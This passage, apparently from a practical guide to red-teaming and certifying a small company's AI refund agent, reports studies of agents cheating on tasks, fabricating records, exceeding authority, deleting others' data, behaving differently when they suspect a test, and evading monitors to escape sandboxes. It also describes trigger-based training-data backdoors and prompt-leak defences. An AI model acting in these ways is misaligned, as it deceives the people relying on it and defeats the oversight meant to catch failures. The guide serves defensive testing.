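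The tests also seem to involve more than paperwork. Sensiba, one of the auditing firms, says an auditor reviews the live product's code, settings and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts before AIUC issues a certificate. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) gives the number of scenarios as more than 5,000. Many are variants of the same attacks, and Mindgard rightly adds that the total matters less than whether the scenarios suit the agent's tools and permissions.

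### Who does the testing, and what follows a failure

AIUC runs the recurring tests itself. The applicant chooses an accredited auditor to examine its controls, and AIUC issues the certificate after reviewing the material. Only one auditor was accredited in February 2026, according to a service listing on Amazon's cloud marketplace (AWS, 2026). BSI, the British standards body, now offers these audits too, and Sensiba has provisional accreditation.

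According to the AWS listing, an auditor may not also help a client prepare. AIUC itself does help, as Sigman (2026) explains in *What is AIUC-1?*, written from the perspective of Schellman, the first accredited auditor. AIUC looks for gaps in the applicant's controls, works with the applicant to close them and then runs the technical tests, after which the auditor carries out the audit. The whole process usually takes four to eight weeks.

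Small developers benefit from this arrangement because they need somebody to explain what to fix. Helping clients repair their agents is also the opposite of box-ticking. But AIUC then tests repairs it helped design, and a failed test would reflect badly on its own advice.

Little is published about what happens after a company fails a test. Under the six testing requirements, the company must keep records of results and fixes, and B001 adds that each problem should have an owner and a deadline that reflects its severity. None of the six sets a pass mark or a penalty, so a customer can't tell from the certificate alone whether attacks on the agent's refund tool succeed one time in a thousand or one time in twenty. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, the certificate lasts 12 months and quarterly tests keep it valid. Mindgard found no published procedure for a company that fails a quarterly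 test, and advises applicants to ask their auditor.

The applicant also has a lot of control over the audit's scope. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", although AIUC did propose a definition to the Financial Stability Board. The vendor therefore decides which product to submit and with which tools and data. The refund company might submit a version that answers questions about orders but can't issue refunds. Shop owners could look the company up in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry and find a genuine certificate, but they would have to read the audit report to learn that it didn't cover the refund tool. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, model version and tools the audit covered, and to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test.

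AIUC is fairly candid about these limits in its filing. It discloses a commercial interest in outside testing and warns that certificates should never replace a buyer's own judgement. It also warns that relying on a few testers or methods can make everyone wrongly confident about the same thing.

### Does selling insurance make AIUC more careful?

AIUC also arranges insurance for agents that hold its certificate. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was the first company with such a policy. Kvist told Goldman that insurance creates a financial reason to reduce risk, since safer agents can get better terms, just as drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags. Kvist also noted that independent bodies, not Toyota, crash-test cars.

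That comparison is too favorable to AIUC. Insurers fund the best-known American crash-test institute, which buys most of its test cars from dealers and publishes the ratings, good or bad. AIUC tests products that their makers submit, and buyers mainly see the ones that passed. Zeltser prefers to compare AIUC with credit-rating agencies, which charged the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. The founders reply that AIUC, unlike a rating agency, would lose money if the agents it certified caused losses.

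The strength of this reply depends on how much AIUC would lose. According to Mindgard, AIUC designs and prices the policies but is not itself a licensed insurer. A partner pays the claims, and AIUC earns a commission, which may include a bonus when claims are low. The real terms aren't public, but suppose a policy costs $10,000 a year and AIUC earns a $2,000 commission and a possible $500 bonus. If the insured agent then causes a $100,000 loss, the partner pays nearly all of it and AIUC loses only the $500 bonus.

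A long run of losses would cost AIUC much more, because the partner could raise its prices or withdraw. AIUC therefore has good reason not to keep certifying bad agents, but little to lose on any one of them. It also has no exposure when a company buys the certificate without the insurance, or when the policy doesn't cover the harm. If the refund agent wrongly turns away customers, for example, those customers bear most of the cost and may never make a claim.

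The insurance probably makes AIUC somewhat more careful than a tester with no stake, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. AIUC earns more if more companies pass, and it bears only part of any losses, and only later. It would have a stronger incentive to be careful if it paid a fixed share of every claim. Publishing claim rates for certified and uncertified agents would also help, although readers would have to treat them as cautiously as the British figures. AIUC is well placed to collect these rates, and Kvist has said that the company will track where agents go wrong.

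### Testers with something else to sell

A tester that also sells guardrails gains by finding many problems, whereas an auditor who wants repeat business may find too few. The seller might report that 30% of attacks succeed, sell the client a filter, and then show that only 2% get through. If the second test reuses the attacks the filter was tuned on, most of the improvement could disappear against new attacks.

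The five-person company can protect itself by having somebody else run the second test with new attacks. It should also compare the filter with cheaper repairs. For example, a few lines of code in the refund tool could check who placed the order, which would stop refunds on other people's orders however persuasive the email was. A vendor's advice can be sound and still promote its product. Mindgard's guide to AIUC-1 sensibly recommends testing between the quarterly checks, and then recommends Mindgard's own platform for doing it.

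A model maker's ownership of a testing tool matters mostly when a developer uses the tool to choose between models, for example by using OpenAI's Promptfoo to compare an OpenAI model with a rival's. There is no sign that OpenAI has tilted the results, and anyone can inspect Promptfoo's open-source code, though not its cloud service. NVIDIA's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT have the same potential conflict of interest, because both companies also release models.

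The bias could arise without dishonesty. If a company trains its models on attacks from its own testing tool, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, the models will do better on that tool than on an unfamiliar one. A developer comparing models should therefore use tools from at least two owners. For a company testing one agent before and after a fix, who owns the tool hardly matters.

### Who has a legal duty to test?

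Most legal requirements to red-team a model apply to developers far larger than the refund company. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to do adversarial testing. The Act presumes that risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes roughly 6 × 8 billion × 10 million calculations, or about 5 × 10^17, which is about one twenty-millionth of the threshold.

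The Act also has a "high-risk" category for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and small companies are not exempt. As adopted, it requires the makers of these systems to test them and meet standards of accuracy and security. For most of these uses, makers can assess their own compliance instead of hiring an outsider. Handling refunds for a shop isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the five-person company would have few duties beyond telling customers they are dealing with an AI. A company of the same size that sold a hiring agent would have many more.

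California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has an even higher threshold of 10^26 calculations. It requires the largest developers to publish their approach to outside assessment but not to hire an assessor. New York City's law does require an outside test and can apply to small employers, but it covers only bias in hiring and promotion tools.

These rules are changing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, and Colorado had already postponed its AI law. A small developer whose product affects jobs, loans or housing should check the current text and dates before deciding that it has no duty to test.

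### How customers and insurers create the demand

Mindgard describes AIUC-1 as voluntary and says that certification alone would not show compliance with the EU AI Act. Companies pay for it mainly because their customers ask for it. Sigman writes that large buyers increasingly include AI governance in their checks on suppliers, and Zeltser considers demand from buyers the clearest reason for a vendor to get certified. A shop with three employees probably won't ask the refund company for a certificate, but a retail chain might refuse to sign without one.

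Pressure from customers can do some good. The British minister said that organisations that require their suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials have fewer security incidents through those suppliers. But careful organisations are more likely to require this, so the comparison has the same weakness as the insurance figures.

Insurers create demand by limiting what their ordinary policies cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a wave of policy terms that exclude losses caused by AI. It proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems, which would give insurers a basis for their prices. The insurer Chubb suggests that brokers ask whether an exclusion applies even when AI only partly caused a loss, and what evidence of governance insurers expect. Specialists such as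 Armilla sell separate AI cover, and *Armilla AI*, from Lloyd's, describes the company as dedicated solely to AI liability. The refund company should read its existing policy before it buys a certificate, because the policy may not cover a mistaken refund.

Certification is expensive for a company this small. AIUC-1 has no list price, and Mindgard considers it realistic mainly for large businesses. At the $1,000 a day assumed earlier, five days of outside testing every quarter would cost $20,000 a year, not counting the audit or the company's own time. The expense could make sense if a single large contract depended on certification. A company that sells only to small shops could instead buy three narrow engagements on the refund tool for less.

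Customers also influence how good the tests are. If a retail chain asks only whether somebody has red-teamed the agent, the cheapest report will satisfy it. Feffer and colleagues list better questions, including how much time and access the testers had, who is responsible for the fixes, and how anyone will know the fixes work. The chain could also ask the company to run the most successful attack from the last report against the current agent while the chain's own staff watch the test ledger.

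## Which failures does an ordinary red-team test miss?

Replaying last quarter's best attack in front of a retail chain shows whether a known trick still works, but it reveals little about how the refund agent behaves when every customer is honest. Suppose the agent is instructed to close all tickets by six o'clock, and one refund depends on the warehouse confirming that a parcel came back. The warehouse doesn't answer, so at ten to six the agent writes "return confirmed" in the record, pays the customer and closes the ticket. An ordinary red-team test would miss this failure because nobody attacked the agent and the test ledger shows only a refund under $100 on the customer's own order.

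garak, PyRIT and most paid engagements test whether an outsider can make a system misbehave. They reveal much less about what it does unprompted. The agent may cheat, by meeting a target in a way that defeats its purpose, as it did with the parcel. It may tell a customer that a manager has seen the complaint when no manager has. It may exceed its authority, for example by cancelling a customer's other orders to prevent more complaints. It may also avoid all of this while it suspects a test, and start once real customers write in.

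### What agents do unprompted

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in five leading models during cybersecurity tasks. It counted any action outside the task's scope or explicitly against the rules as cheating, and it didn't prompt any model to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. AISI used a language model to check each agent's reasoning and actions for cheating. This monitor may have missed some cases, so AISI treats the resulting rates as minimums.

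In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) found that telling agents not to cheat reduced cheating overall but did not eliminate it. The study tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. Some models searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the files that ran the test. Without a warning, 37.1% of all passes involved cheating, and excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. The strictest instructions, which listed the prohibited behaviours and threatened automatic failure, cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and the warnings made four models more likely to cheat. Kouremetis published the study at Dreadnode, which sells AI testing. Hacking exercises also reward getting round obstacles, so a support agent might cheat much less.

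User reports suggest that agents do more than they were asked more often than they cheat on a task's checks. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public complaints about agents so far. A language model labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking (cheating on a task's checks). It rated 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about a test result the agent quietly faked.

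An agent that behaves well alone may behave worse alongside other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, built on six leading models, that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, including agents that rarely did so alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. If the five-person company runs several refund agents that read each other's closed tickets, one false "return confirmed" could lead the others to confirm returns falsely too. A test of a single agent with an empty history wouldn't reveal this.

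### How Petri looks for misconduct

Petri is a free tool for finding this kind of behaviour. Anthropic released it in October 2025. An attacker model in PyRIT pushes towards an objective, whereas Petri can also set up a situation and leave the target to choose. An audit goes through these steps:

1. The user writes a seed, a short plain-language description of a situation to explore, or picks one from Petri's library.
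2. An auditor model plays everyone except the target. It writes the users' messages, invents tools for the target and makes up what those tools return.
3. The target replies or calls a tool, and the auditor decides what to do next. By default, an audit lasts up to 30 turns.
4. If an approach leads nowhere, the auditor can rewind the conversation to an earlier point and try another.
5. A judge model reads the whole transcript, including the abandoned branches, and scores it from 1 to 10 on more than 35 dimensions, most of them kinds of bad conduct.

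For the refund agent, a seed could describe the six o'clock deadline and the unresponsive warehouse. The auditor would then play the customer, the order system and the warehouse.

When Petri launched, Anthropic published results for 14 leading models on 111 seeds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did best overall, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates. Some models that found apparent wrongdoing in a fictional company tried to report it even when the company's actions were plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the sea. These models are now old. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and results for newer models, and AISI has used Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

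A Petri ranking put Anthropic's own model at or near the top, which was bound to invite suspicion. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, so that people will see Petri's results as neutral. Version 3.0 made Petri easier to adapt to different targets, and Meridian Labs had reached version 3.0.9 by May 2026.

### Can five people run it?

Anyone comfortable with a command line can run Petri's standard scenarios. The user names three models, an auditor, a target and a judge, and starts the audit with a single command. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* warns that a weak auditor is the most common cause of disappointing results, and recommends the strongest available model as judge. The small model on the company's own machine could therefore be the target but shouldn't be the auditor or judge.

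The cost is modest, at about $180 for a hundred 30-turn audits, though rewinding would raise it. This estimate assumes that each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, and that the auditor rereads the whole conversation and writes 500 tokens each turn. Over 30 turns, the auditor reads 465,000 tokens and writes 15,000, which costs $1.62 at an assumed $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. A judge that reads the final 30,000 tokens once and writes 2,000 adds $0.20, at $5 and $25 per million.

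Testing the real agent takes more work. By default the auditor invents the tools, so Petri would test the company's model in an imaginary shop. To include the agent's own software, a programmer has to write Python code that connects it to Petri. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* add-on runs audits inside real agent software, but its ready-made versions are for the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI.

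A beginner can read the output, because the judge writes a summary and cites the messages behind each score above 1. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises checking first whether the audit itself worked. Four of the scores show whether the auditor failed to build a coherent scenario, the conversation went in circles, the situation was unrealistic, or the target recognised that it was being tested. If any of these happened, a good conduct score means little.

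Meridian Labs also recommends comparing runs instead of relying on absolute scores, so the company should keep the same seeds and judge when it tests its model before and after fine-tuning. By default, Petri averages the scores from repeated runs of a scenario. If the agent behaves perfectly in four runs (a score of 1) and lies badly in the fifth (a 9), the average is 2.6, which looks harmless. The company should set Petri to report the maximum instead.

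Auditors also make mistakes. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor for alarming results or for finding a behaviour they had planted, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it hadn't established. Petri's ordinary auditors haven't had this training, but somebody should still read the cited messages before rewriting the agent because of a bad score.

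### Gray Swan's tracker

A company that only wants to choose a base model can look up how the candidates behave. In December 2026 Gray Swan, the security company that runs the public red-teaming contests, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 17 benchmarks. One measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The tracker gives results for 20 models on 25 scenarios, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest cheating rate.

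| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (best) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (worst) | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

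Three of the five models in the table come from Google, and their rates range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a maker's name is a poor predictor of a model's rate. A low average can also hide a problem concentrated in one scenario. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs of one scenario, and never in the other 24, would average 0.8%. If that scenario resembled the company's product, the model with the lowest rate in the table might be a bad choice.

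Gray Swan sells testing, so a table with large gaps between models is good publicity for it. Gray Swan also keeps the test items private, which stops developers from training on them but prevents outsiders from checking whether the scenarios are fair. The differences in the table are probably too large for either problem to explain. A bigger limitation for the five-person company is that the tracker tests models as released, and fine-tuning can change how a model behaves as well as what it refuses.

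### When the model suspects a test

All these tests rely on a model behaving the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its makers intend.

A model can consider whether it is being tested without letting that affect what it does. Anthropic tried to measure how often it did have an effect by examining the model's internal states during its automated audits. In 43% of transcripts, the sense of being in a test appeared to shape a real choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic reported neither how much the model's behaviour changed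 nor whether it changed for the better, so readers can't tell how far to discount the audit.

As calculated earlier, 300 independent attempts with no failures are still consistent with a true failure rate of about 1%. But if the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, only the other attempts show what it would do with real customers. The failure rate with those customers could then be slightly or far above 1%, depending on how many of the 300 attempts the model suspected were tests.

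| Share of attempts in which suspicion improves behaviour | Informative attempts | Failure rate that a clean result can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1.0% |
| 43% | 171 | 1.7% |
| 96% | 12 | 22% |

The last row is a worst case because it assumes that the model acts differently whenever it suspects, even briefly, that it is being tested. The percentages also come from one of the strongest models, and the company's much smaller model may detect tests less often. But the company's test copy contains fake customers and orders, and almost any model would detect a test after a run of emails from people called Test Customer.

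Reading the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion helps only if the model writes its suspicions down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's work, says that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. A model that can do this much unwritten thinking could recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception in AI, expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they know they are being tested.

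A bad result remains much more informative than a good one. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then replayed the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

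Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes everything as simulated. If the refund agent invents a warehouse confirmation and its reasoning mentions that the customer is probably fake, the company should still treat that as a failure, because the agent could do the same with a real customer.

### Behaviour hidden in training data

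A red-team test can miss some failures even when the model does not detect that it is being tested. Someone who tampers with a model's training data can give it a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so a test that doesn't include it will miss the backdoor.

A larger scan doesn't help much. Suppose someone has planted a trigger phrase that they can use whenever they like, but that turns up by chance in only one of every 100,000 emails. A scan with 5,000 different prompts has about a 5% chance of including the phrase, and collecting five replies to each prompt doesn't improve the odds.

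Mixing a doubtful dataset into plenty of good data can make it more dangerous. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke and colleagues found that poisoned examples with little or no effect on their own produced a backdoor once the researchers added clean examples of the same kind. The proposed explanation is that a model trained only on poisoned data associates the odd behaviour with the whole task, while the contrast with clean examples leads it to associate the behaviour with the trigger instead. The study used small models, and in one experiment the hidden behaviour was merely answering in German, so it doesn't show how often this happens in real products.

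A company that buys a set of sample support conversations might fine-tune a trial model on them, find nothing when it tests that model, and then add the set to its own data. The final model could be compromised even though the trial model was clean. The company therefore needs to test the final model, but that test will probably not include the trigger either. Removing the trigger from the poisoned examples eliminated the effect in the German experiment, but a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't do that.

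The five-person company's own support conversations sound safer, but customers wrote half of that text, and anyone can email a shop.

### Gaps that packaged tools may close

Cheating and exceeding authority should become easier to test, because both can leave a record. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adapts a set of coding tasks so that each contains a shortcut, and software can detect whether an agent takes it without a person or a model having to judge. The tasks are publicly available. The refund company could do something similar by leaving a fake file of manager override codes in its test copy and logging any attempt to open it. Vendors could easily sell tests like these as a package for common kinds of agent.

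A log of tool calls, like the test ledger, is already enough to catch an agent lying about its own actions. Catching other kinds of deception requires a judge, which will sometimes be wrong.

Better auditors are likely to become cheaper. Rosu and Wang changed their method to compare pairs of investigations and include targets with nothing to find. After these changes, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, matched the much larger Opus 4.6 as an auditor. They have published the code. Dish could also cover more kinds of agent, which would make tests harder to recognise.

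### Problems that large laboratories still have

More realistic tests may make a model less likely to suspect it is being tested, but nobody can yet reliably say how a suspicious model would have behaved if it hadn't been suspicious. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its own assessment that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes, and that misbehaviour that depends on context may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. A backdoor is an extreme case of context-dependent misbehaviour.

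Models that resist investigation are another unsolved problem. Rosu and Wang cite AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark on which the auditing systems developers use largely failed against models hardened to hide their behaviour. Their own small auditor worked on some of the benchmark's targets, but their main tests used behaviours planted in a model's instructions, which are easier to uncover than behaviours trained into the weights.

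Monitoring the agent after release would catch some of what testing misses, but monitoring is getting harder too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In one of AISI's simulations, models tried to break out of a restricted environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it tried in the least protected environment, it escaped without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

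## What must the developer still do itself?

A scanner can attack the refund agent, and a hired firm can interpret the results. The five-person company still has to decide which harms matter, give the testers realistic access, judge which findings are serious, fix them and test again. Majumdar and colleagues warn that without this follow-up, red-teaming becomes a "performative exercise". The few available figures on what happens after a test suggest that companies leave most serious findings about AI systems unfixed.

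### Deciding what to test

OWASP, the security nonprofit, published its first red-teaming guide in January 2025 (OWASP, 2025), and its *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* now lists a newer GenAI Red Teaming Manual, released for public comment on 1 July 2026. The manual divides a test into eight phases, according to NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to it. A contractor can handle the middle phases, from mapping the system's entry points to attacking it and measuring the damage. But the first phase sets the objectives and rules, and the last turns successful attacks into permanent tests and monitoring rules, so both need people who know the product and can change it.

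OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* advises starting with a list of every AI system in use, rated by its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and the harm it could do. Each system should have a named owner. The five-person company might list the refund agent, a chatbot that answers from public help pages, and a coding assistant that can edit the refund tool. The coding assistant is easy to forget, but one bad edit by it could remove the refund tool's $100 limit.

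The choice of tools also limits what a test can find. CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design* gives the example of a bank that could have a red team test either its building or its employees. Lockpicks would help in testing the building but look suspicious in a test of the employees. If the tools don't match what the bank is worried about, the test can give it a false sense of security.

Some organisations use an outside list to decide what to test for. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with it for *Organization Matters*. One had tested a government chatbot for four to five thousand sensitive terms listed by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet. Similarly, at a company that runs only garak's default probes, nobody has chosen what to look for.

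The company also decides how realistic the test is. The test copy of the agent should have the same model, instructions, tools, guardrails and spending limits as the live one, with only the customers and payments faked. If the copy lacks a spending limit, the report will include losses that couldn't happen in the live system. If it has an extra filter left over from development, the report will miss some losses that the live agent could cause.

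### Choosing an outside tester

OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, published in February 2026, is meant to help buyers tell serious testing from a packaged set of jailbreaks. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* summarises its warning signs, including stock jailbreaks presented as original work, promises of complete coverage, and tests that look only at the model's output. The last of these should rule out any vendor for the refund agent. Good vendors produce results the client can reproduce, write attacks for the client's own system, and have people verify serious findings.

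The criteria treat systems that call tools as advanced, so the refund agent counts as advanced despite its size. usd (2026), a German firm that sells penetration tests, considers the split between simple and advanced systems too broad, since even a basic chatbot may trigger actions. It also objects that the criteria emphasise automated tools and neglect the software around the model. usd has an interest in selling expert-led tests, but its point about the surrounding software applies here. If a customer could see other people's orders by changing a number in a web address, no attack on the model would reveal it. OWASP's *AI security testing* accordingly lists conventional penetration testing as one of its three strategies.

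### How often do companies fix what testers find?

The best figures come from Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), which analyses more than 16,500 penetration tests by the security firm Cobalt. Clients had resolved 38% of the high-risk findings from tests of AI and language-model applications, up from 21% a year earlier but still the lowest share for any type of test. The typical organisation resolves 86% of its high-risk findings of all kinds. High-risk findings are also more common in AI tests, where they make up 32% of findings, compared with 12% overall. At these rates, an AI test with 25 findings would produce eight high-risk ones, and the client would resolve about three of them.

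The 38% and the 86% aren't quite comparable, because one appears to be a share of findings and the other describes a typical organisation. The figures also come from Cobalt, which sells the tests, and they don't show why AI findings go unfixed. Managers may not realise how many go unfixed. In a survey for the same report, 57% of top executives said their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of practitioners agreed.

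Developers respond inconsistently when outsiders report flaws. For *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), researchers reported flaws in AI email agents to 67 vendors. Only 22 acknowledged the problem, and the flaws remained at the time of publication. For *Whisper Leak* (2025), researchers told 28 model providers about a way to extract information indirectly. Within five months, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had fixed the problem, while others declined or never replied.

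Some AI flaws have no obvious fix. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) quotes OpenAI's policy that safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The way flaws are reported also affects whether they get fixed. In ordinary software, *SoK* (2026) found that outside maintainers fixed only 5% to 26% of the reports that finders sent them in bulk. A developer would probably do no better with a spreadsheet of 500 flagged replies.

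Ren and colleagues describe pressure on red teams inside companies. Eleven of their participants said red-teaming began only after the product was built, and four said it sometimes began just before release, when a serious finding means expensive rework. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the defenders should win. Another team paused the sensors behind a weather-prediction system, and when the defenders had no way to fix the flaw, furious managers ordered the attacks to stop. The founders of a five-person company could feel the same pressure the week before a launch, even without separate teams of attackers and defenders.

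This evidence is thin because the interviews were few and all in one country, and most of the figures come from a testing firm's clients or from researchers' disclosures. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* interviewed 22 practitioners about datasets, types of harm and evaluation, but not about repairs. Nobody appears to have followed a group of small developers from the test report to the repaired product.

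### Judging which findings are serious

A judge that sees only the text can't always tell whether something went wrong. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a study of AI hiring systems, gives the example of an instruction to waive a required qualification and shortlist a candidate. The instruction is an attack if it comes from an ordinary evaluator, but a valid exception if it comes from an authenticated administrator. Likewise, a logged-in shop owner may tell the refund agent to pay before a parcel comes back, but a customer may not. The company and its shops therefore have to write down who may authorise what.

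Suppose the company has read the 67 flagged replies from its earlier report and found the 18 real failures, and that these failures have three causes.

| Failure | Successful attacks | Cost each time | Order of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises a replacement that the shop doesn't offer | 11 | An apology, or about $20 | Third |
| Refunds somebody else's order | 5 | Up to $100, and easy to repeat | Second |
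| Sends a customer's address to a stranger | 2 | Irreversible, and the company may have to report it by law | First |

The most frequent failure is the least urgent. Grouping the failures by cause also gives the company three problems to fix instead of 18 prompts to block.

### Comparing the fixes

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested some of the easiest fixes. They put three secrets in the instructions of an application built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the model's safety filters off. An attacker model tried to extract the secrets, sending ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds and adapting the most successful ones. The table shows when each defence suffered a critical leak. Revealing all three secrets is enough for a leak to count as critical.

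| Defence | Round of critical leak |
|---|---|
| Filter on incoming messages | 39 |
| Rules in the prompt against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Markers telling the model to treat the user's text as data | 84 |
| Instructions ranked above the user's text | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Check on outgoing replies, in ordinary code | None in 15,000 attacks |

The last result is less impressive than it looks because the check blocks replies that contain pieces of the hidden instructions, and the scoring looks for similar matches. A secret spelled backwards could get past both. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that encoded or reworded leaks would escape. Most of the team works at Swept AI, which sells testing. Combining weak defences also helped more in their tests than their summary suggests. With every defence except the outgoing check in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked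 something, and none leaked a whole secret.

A check in ordinary code works better on actions than on text, because an attacker can reword text to evade the check but can't disguise a refund that way. Besides checking who placed the order, the refund tool can reject an order that it has already refunded. It should also send money only to the card that paid, so that an attacker who gets past the first check still gets no money.

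*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) reports that Microsoft similarly advises preventing data leaks by isolating untrusted input and using fixed rules to block data from leaving. For machinery that could injure people, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires the equipment or a separate controller to enforce limits, such as those on speed and force, whatever the model outputs.

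Guardrail models are easy to add but may recognise mainly familiar attacks. Young (2025) tested ten of them in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. The best overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of public test prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. The new prompts were deliberately subtler, and a reasonable person might not block all of them, such as a question about what protects against social engineering. The same guardrail wrongly blocked 8.8% of harmless prompts. At that rate, it would block about 264 of a shop's 3,000 harmless emails a month.

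A different base model may resist attacks for longer. Without added defences, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed everything to Deep and colleagues' attacker within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak. But each model was attacked by a copy of itself, so Claude may have been a weaker attacker. Models also differ widely in how often they cheat, so switching to one that resists attacks for longer could lead to more cheating.

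The five-person company can retrain its model because it holds the weights. *LLM Harms* (2025) cites a replication on Llama-3-8B in which training on a set of written principles cut jailbreak success by 41%. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) describes a lighter method that places about five specially trained tokens before the input. It worked well for four small models on five benchmarks, but adaptive attackers have broken many defences that did well on benchmarks.

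The hours in this comparison are assumptions for the refund agent.

| Fix | Work | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Changed prompt | 2 hours | Weak against a persistent attacker, but useful for honest misunderstandings |
| Guardrail | 20 hours, plus a check on every email | Better against known attacks than new ones; blocks some honest customers |
| Narrower permissions | 24 hours | Strong, because the limit holds whatever the model writes; can't detect a plausible lie |
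| Different base model | 60 hours, including new fine-tuning and tests | Varies by model, and makes earlier test results obsolete |
| Retraining | 60 hours, plus computing | Moderate at best, and may weaken other refusals |

Narrower permissions should come first for anything that moves money or data. A changed prompt is enough for the false promise of a replacement.

### Why a perfect retest can mislead

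If a report lists 60 successful attacks, blocking those 60 prompts won't fix the agent's weakness, though it is the quickest way to improve the score. An attacker only has to rephrase them. In one of Deep and colleagues' examples, the target blocked a request that used the term "system prompt" but answered one that described the same thing in other words.

The company can detect this by holding back some attacks. Suppose the tester supplies 200 attacks of ten different kinds, and 60 succeed. The people making the repairs see only seven kinds. Splitting the attacks at random would put near-copies in both groups, so the company should hold back three whole kinds. The results might look like this:

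| | Before repair | After blocking the reported prompts | After fixing the refund tool |
|---|---|---|---|
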